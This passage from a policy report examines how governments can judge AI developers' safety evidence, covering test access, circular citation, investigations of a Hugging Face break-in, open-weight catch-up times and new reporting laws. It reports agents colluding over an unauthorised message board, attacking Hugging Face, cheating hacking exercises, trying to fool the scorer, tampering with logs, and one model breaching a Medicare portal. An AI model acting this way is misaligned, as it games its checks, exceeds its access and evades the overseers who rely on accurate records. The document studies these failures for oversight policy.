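| The White House reversed its decision | The Telegraph | No |
| AISI is testing Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan | Yes, Narayan himself |
| AISI will be able to test the latest generation of models | Narayan, who was "very confident" | Only as a prediction |

The only model Narayan named came from Google, which wasn't one of the two companies in Politico's report. So his announcement doesn't show that AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or any new OpenAI model.

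Some news reports were more definite than the evidence. Politico described a request to two companies. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* called it a policy that "required White House approval first", and Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the administration had "blocked access" for testing bodies outside the US. A committee that cited either of the last two articles would present an anonymous account of a request as an established ban.

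The length of the interruption is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. But AISI had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so for that model the interruption lasted at least 40 days.

A tester that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason not to offend them. AISI doesn't seem to have held back in this case, since it published its unflattering results on Astra four days after Politico's story. Still, outsiders can't see results a tester decides not to publish.

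Narayan acknowledged that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, had already asked him whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The access dispute strengthens the case for a legal duty to share models. But a British law would be hard to enforce if the US government told American companies not to comply.

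### When one test looks like two

Circular citation happens when a finding is repeated across several documents and then mistaken for new evidence. For example, a government institute tests a model, the developer reports the result in its system card, and a public assessment cites the card. Readers may then think the developer produced the result. If the assessment cites both the card and the institute, they may think two organisations ran separate tests and reached the same result.

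OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, includes AISI's finding that the model went after targets outside its exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI published results itself on 28 September, and news coverage gave a rate of 29.2% for completed attacks. Both figures come from AISI and describe different measurements, but a committee clerk who found one in the card and the other in the news could easily report that the company found a lower rate than the government did.

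AISI made a related mistake in its Trends Report, where the "external investigations" supporting its own finding on sandbagging were a single Anthropic system card. If the next International AI Safety Report cites AISI as saying that government testers and external investigators both found no spontaneous sandbagging, Anthropic's statement about its own models will, after two citations, be presented as independent confirmation, even though nobody misstated the test results.

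Naming the tester as well as the document prevents most of this. The UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), for example, says that Anthropic had announced Mythos and that testing by AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than others. Even a business leader who has never heard of AISI can see that the claim about Mythos's abilities didn't come from the company selling it. For Astra, "AISI's test, as summarised by OpenAI" would show both who ran the test and who reported it.

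### Two reports on the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI and METR both published reports on the break-in on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is the company's own account of the attack, which it traced to its agents on 20 July and then moved to contain. METR focused on what the agents did, how they worked together and why. It sent two staff members and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

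METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents found within four hours a way to cheat on an entire set of hacking exercises. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

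METR's most useful addition is probably its judgement about motive. It concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. Better protection of the answers might have stopped agents that wanted to steal them, but if the agents were trying to understand and influence the scoring, the problem may lie in how OpenAI trained them to pursue high scores. Although OpenAI could have reached the same conclusion, it has an obvious interest in how people explain its failure.

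The evidence for that conclusion still came from OpenAI. Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its systems, but only OpenAI held the agents' reasoning. The investigators also had little time. To read everything, the three of them would have needed to get through eight messages or files a minute, eight hours a day, for their whole time on site. They must have relied on samples, software or OpenAI's help to find the important ones.

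OpenAI also influenced the investigation's scope. Greenblatt says his figure of 1,200 agents covers 7 to 13 July, "the period OpenAI defined as in-scope for this incident". Redwood Research's copy of the report (2026) gives a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's model had entered the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, before either period began, so even a flawless investigation could have missed that breach.

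OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders investigate before much of the story was public, and for allowing them to publish unflattering findings. One of the investigators writes in Planned Obsolescence that the work began a week before OpenAI revealed some of the facts in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference.

METR wants future investigations to go much further. According to The Decoder, it says they should establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. It also wants investigators to look for the root cause, for example by tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, and to check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, compared with the six days spent in August, though a narrower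 one could establish the basic facts sooner.

Redwood Research published the same report on its own site, and Greenblatt summarised it separately, so all three publications describe one investigation. OpenAI's report isn't a fully independent check on that investigation, because both draw on OpenAI's records.

### When should governments believe a developer?

Some evidence can come only from a developer. No outsider could have replayed the coding tasks of OpenAI's staff without the company's records, and a careful self-report of that kind may be the best evidence a government can get about behaviour in ordinary use.

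Developers are also more credible when they admit something damaging, because people seldom invent facts that hurt them. Courts sometimes accept second-hand statements for the same reason. OpenAI's disclosure of the Medicare breach is a strong example, since the agency might never have noticed the breach. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face is a weaker example, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and somebody might have traced it to OpenAI anyway.

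A developer's warning that its model is dangerous can be much stronger evidence than its assurance that the model is safe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous. Developers call 40% of dangerous models dangerous and, out of caution, 5% of safe ones. If the developer says this model is dangerous, the chance that it is rises to 89% (0.40 divided by 0.45). If the developer says it is safe, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to 39% (0.60 divided by 1.55).

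But a warning can also serve a company's interest. Saying that a model is extraordinarily good at hacking also tells customers and investors that it is very capable. If developers called 20% of safe models dangerous, a warning would raise the chance that a model is dangerous only to 67%. Warnings are most convincing when the company gives something up, as OpenAI did when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

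There is a case for distrusting developers' safety reports even if nobody lies, because developers choose the tests, write the thresholds and decide when to publish. Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in a way that seems to make it harder to reach, and OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach twelve weeks after it happened. Developers can also mislead by choosing which honest test results to emphasise. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of four unrelated tests has a 30% chance of missing this. The chance that at least one test gives a reassuring result is 76%, so a company that wants such a result to emphasise will usually have one.

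Governments should take a developer's warning seriously at once, but ask for outside evidence before relying on a reassurance. False reassurance could leave hospitals or power companies unprepared for an attack, which is worse than the delay to a useful product that a false alarm may cause.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators be embedded in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not others did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

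Embedded evaluators could solve several of the problems described above because they could see models that the company never releases, follow training as it happens and return to a question when the first answer looks doubtful. They would also be better able to find root causes. METR's two investigations suggest that evaluators can learn much more when they have more time. METR produced an account of one incident after six days at OpenAI, and an estimate of how fast Anthropic as a whole was improving its models after eleven weeks of work.

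The Anthropic investigation also shows that access alone doesn't guarantee independence, because the company still decided which evidence to redact and which checks to allow. A permanent evaluator could face the same restrictions every month. Working beside the company's staff for a long time might also make an evaluator more sympathetic to them, but the company would find it harder to present only its best work.

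Embedding an evaluator at Anthropic might not have helped AISI in the autumn either. The White House reportedly wanted an American review before British testers saw the models, so it would probably have objected to a British evaluator inside the company too.

The independence of outside testing depends largely on who selects and pays the evaluators, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they can publish when it objects. If they can publish their own findings, those are class 3, like AISI's. If they report only to the company, which decides what to print in its system card, the findings are class 2, regardless of how much the evaluators have seen.

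## Do developers' findings reach governments early enough to serve as a warning?

A company that releases a closed model can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users, but the developer of an open-weight model can't reliably do any of this, because people can strip the safeguards from their own copies and nobody can recall them. A closed model's system card is therefore a rough preview of what anyone may be able to do some months later, once an open-weight model catches up. A government that reads the card on the day of release has those months to prepare. AISI calls them "preparation time" for the people who defend computer systems.

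### How much of the warning is left

OpenAI published its system card for ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and, as a precaution, treated the model as having High capability in biology. Bengio and colleagues described that decision in the First Key Update on 15 October, 90 days later. Their next full report came out on 3 February 2026, 201 days after the card.

The open-weight lag determines how much warning was left on each date. AISI put the lag at four to eight months in December 2025, using other organisations' test scores. In July 2026 AISI published its own figure of four to seven months, for cyber tasks only. The table adds these lags to the system card's date.

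| | Four months (low end of both ranges) | Seven months (high end, cyber) | Eight months (high end, general tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models catch up | 17 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 17 March 2026 |
| Warning for a reader of the system card | 123 days | 215 days | 243 days |
| Warning for a reader of the First Key Update | 33 days | 125 days | 153 days |
| Warning for a reader of the 2026 report | None (78 days late) | 14 days | 42 days |

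A government that waited for the Key Update would have lost 37% of its warning time if the lag was eight months, and 73% if it was four. A government that waited for the full report might have had no warning. These figures rest on projected dates, and an open-weight model could have caught up earlier or later on any particular ability.

The delay also did little to make the finding more reliable. Bengio and colleagues put OpenAI's decision in context but didn't test the model, so the finding was still class 1 after 201 days. A review that more than 30 countries comment on can't serve as an early warning, so a ministry that wants one has to read the system cards itself.

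Governments also learned late how much warning time they had. Officials who read the Key Update in October 2025 did not yet have AISI's estimates from that December and the following July. The July range was shorter than AISI's earlier range of six to ten months, so officials who planned around the earlier range would have expected two or three months more warning than they had.

The two ends of the July range come from different tests. AISI found that on short tasks GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, it only got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The longer lag may be more relevant because a real attacker has to complete a whole attack, but AISI considers that evidence weaker because it has only a few simulated networks.

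Open-weight models can also make attacks much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on AISI's simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### Why the lag may be different in biology

OpenAI's precaution was about biology, but neither lag was measured for biology. The general tests mostly cover skills such as mathematics and coding, and AISI warns readers not to generalize from its cyber results to other abilities.

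A US government test shows how much the gap can vary between subjects. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading American models, and the table gives some of the results.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
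| Research-style science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Difficult multiple-choice science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |

DeepSeek's model scored less than half as high as GPT-5.5 at hacking, but it came close to GPT-5.5 on both science tests and slightly beat Opus 4.6 on one. If dangerous knowledge of biology follows the science scores, governments may have much less warning than the general lag suggests. But the science tests are a poor guide to that knowledge because they mix biology with physics and chemistry, they don't measure whether a model helps anyone in a laboratory, and scores near 100% leave little room for the best models to outscore the rest.

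The lag in biology could also be longer than the general lag. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of a model's training data, which would weaken its knowledge of virology with little effect on its coding ability. Two open-weight models with the same general score could then differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a biological weapon.

Another difficulty is that ChatGPT agent's "High" label was precautionary, so there is no measured level of ability for an open-weight model to match. To find how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology, testers would have to give the same tests to closed models with their safeguards off and to each new open-weight model. AISI could probably do this with its private exams, though it might have security reasons for not publishing the result.

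### A warning within the month

AISI showed in 2026 that an independent evaluation can be published almost as early as a system card. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and AISI published its evaluation of the model's hacking skills the same month. If open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, they would have caught up between August and November. Readers of AISI's evaluation therefore had nearly all of that time to prepare, and the UK government used the result in its open letter warning businesses.

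This warning came sooner than the international report's account of ChatGPT agent and was better supported, since it was class 3. AISI could work quickly because it had access to the model and had already built the tests, which a computer can largely score. Studies of novices in a laboratory take much longer. The Hong trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in 2026, more than four months after the release of every model it tested.

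The usual lag before open-weight models catch up is less certain to apply to Mythos Preview. AISI says its July measurement doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Governments will have more time if open-weight models take longer than usual, but it would be unwise to count on that, because the lag had just shortened.

Early warning is also most useful to people who can act on it. AISI's idea of preparation time depends on defenders being able to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar models. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations, a British hospital could read about the danger but couldn't use the model to look for flaws in its own systems.

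### Less paperwork, easier testing

Developers of open-weight models often publish detailed performance scores but much less about dangerous abilities and safeguards, so governments may have no useful system card to read. However, anyone with enough computing power can download these models and test them without asking permission.

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware in April 2026, so its results are class 4. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. A government that relied on DeepSeek's figures would have thought American companies' system cards gave it only two months' warning, rather than about eight.

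Both sets of scores could be accurate, because the difference came largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek reported tests on which its model did well, and CAISI added others, including some it keeps private. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead, so it also had a reason to prefer unflattering tests. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly.

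To combine the tests, CAISI used a statistical model from school examinations. The chance that AI model i succeeds at task j is p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converted ability into points, with every 200 points roughly tripling the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro completes half the time.

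CAISI's single score gives equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so it can't show how results differ between them. A government worried about one of these subjects should look at the separate results. On its short hacking tasks, AISI put the same DeepSeek model about five months behind.

British and American government testers jointly assessed another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Moonshot released the weights and its technical report after the assessment, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so the governments' findings came before the developer's full account.

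UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in the attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, had averaged 16 steps and never finished, so the result fits the lag AISI usually finds.

K3 was weaker at turning known software flaws into attacks. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target in 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average. If the tasks were independent, zero successes in 41 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The testers call their assessment preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

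The comparison probably makes K3 look less dangerous than it is in practice. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal choosing between the public versions might therefore get more help from K3, despite its lower score.

Four days is very little warning, and neither government could have stopped Moonshot from releasing the weights. By the time officials can test an open-weight model, most of their time to prepare has gone. Evidence on closed models that came out months earlier gives them more time, even if the developers produced much of it themselves.

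### What developers have to report by law

The European Union and three American states now require some of this reporting. In the EU, developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and signatories report to the European Commission's AI Office. California's law has applied since January 2026 and directs reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

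The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and amendments have brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits.

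| Rules | Who receives what | When | Who checks it | Can a public assessment use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office: a report on each new model's risks | Normally by release | The Commission can demand more evidence and test the model | Only if the developer publishes a summary |
| California SB 53 | The public: a transparency report. Emergency office: summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | At release; normally every three months; within 15 days of discovery | The office reviews incident reports; no audit | Transparency report, yes; summaries, no; anonymised incident data from 2027 |
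| New York RAISE Act | The public: a transparency report. An office in the Department of Financial Services: summaries and incident reports | At release; normally every three months; within 72 hours | The office reviews incident reports; no audit | Transparency report, yes; summaries only in confidence; yearly state report from 2028 |
| Illinois audits | The public and the state's emergency agency: a redacted audit report | Yearly from 2028, within 30 days of the developer receiving it | An independent auditor | Yes, apart from the redactions |

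The AI Office is in the strongest position of the four recipients. It should get more detail than a public system card contains, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models itself or appoint experts to do so. But the Office receives the report at about the time the card comes out, so it gets no earlier warning. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely officials examine them.

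In California, a developer can meet the duty to publish a transparency report with a system card that contains the required information. The law therefore makes an existing industry practice mandatory without requiring much more evidence, but it does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer makes them reasonably and in good faith.

The summaries of risks from internal use could give California an earlier warning than any system card. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, and some models never reach the public. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it never had to publish a transparency report, but any assessment of catastrophic risk from the model's internal use should appear in these summaries. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to send them, which will exclude some of the companies whose open-weight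 models eventually catch up.

California's AI law exempts the summaries from the state's public records law and leaves them off its list of documents that officials may pass to the federal government. CalMatters (2025) describes the AI law's transparency measures as falling short of full public visibility. California's emergency office could therefore know about a danger months before AISI or the international report's writers do. There is a good case for secrecy, since the summaries may describe weaknesses in an unreleased model, but it doesn't require keeping them from other governments' testers.

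New York's law is better in this respect. The New York State Senate's text lets the new office share both summaries and incident reports with "other governmental entities", and they stay exempt from public disclosure. The wording doesn't clearly exclude a foreign body such as AISI, though New York might be reluctant to send an American company's secrets abroad. The office can also include anything it considers relevant to the safety of these models in its yearly report, so it could publish a general warning without naming a company.

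The incident reports may leave out a good deal, because California and New York define a "critical safety incident" narrowly and in almost the same words. It must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach in Australia probably wouldn't have qualified, since it apparently hurt nobody. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, recommends that California make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents and strengthen its system for evaluating models.

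*Trust but Verify* presents California's law as a way for officials to verify companies' claims, but the law gives the emergency office no right to test a model or search a company's records. Much of the verification will depend on the threat of penalties and on whistleblowers, whom the law protects. The office has at least gained some expertise from one of the report's contributors, who now works there.

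### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois comes closest to putting an auditor inside the company. Skadden reports that the auditor must be competent in the safety of the most capable models and must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require that this happen on its premises and forbid note-taking.

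The auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework and the law, not whether a model is safe. The auditor could find that the company had skipped a test it promised to run, or had described the result misleadingly. But the bill doesn't require the auditor to repeat the test. If the framework sets a threshold too high, a company could pass every audit and still release a dangerous model.

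The audits will also come too late to warn anyone about a particular model. Suppose a company releases a model in March 2028 and receives its audit report in January 2029. If open-weight models lag by four to eight months, they would have caught up between July and November 2028. A good audit would still help governments judge how much to trust the company's next system card.

Another useful idea in the Illinois bill is that developers must publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form. Anyone writing a public assessment could then compare every company's thresholds, results and outside testers without searching through hundreds of pages. But the bill doesn't prescribe a common format, and without one the comparison would be much harder.

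### How medicines regulators use company evidence

Governments have long relied on companies' evidence about their own products. An American company that wants to sell a new medicine normally pays for the trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees the plan before the trials begin and later receives data on individual patients. Its inspectors can visit a trial site and compare those data with the original records. The company can't sell the medicine until the FDA approves it.

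A company's trial is still a self-report, but officials have had a chance to find mistakes in it, which they usually don't get with a system card. Governments don't normally see a developer's test plan in advance, so they can't tell whether the developer left out disappointing results, and they seldom receive the full records of what a model did.

Copying the whole drug-approval system would cause problems. An FDA review often takes ten months or more, so an open-weight model could match a closed one before officials decided whether to allow the closed one on the market. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have downloaded, whereas a regulator can order a company to withdraw a medicine. AI models, unlike medicines, may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

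The right to inspect records would be easier to adopt, because inspectors don't have to look at everything. In 2007 the US health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites. That is probably too few, but a company can't know in advance which sites the FDA will choose. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks would suit this kind of check well. If OpenAI's monitor had missed serious misbehaviour in 1% of the tasks, an inspector who read 300 random tasks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. For the same chance of catching misbehaviour as rare as the 0.06% that OpenAI reported, the inspector would need to read about 5,000 tasks, which is a lot of work but less than a tenth of the total.
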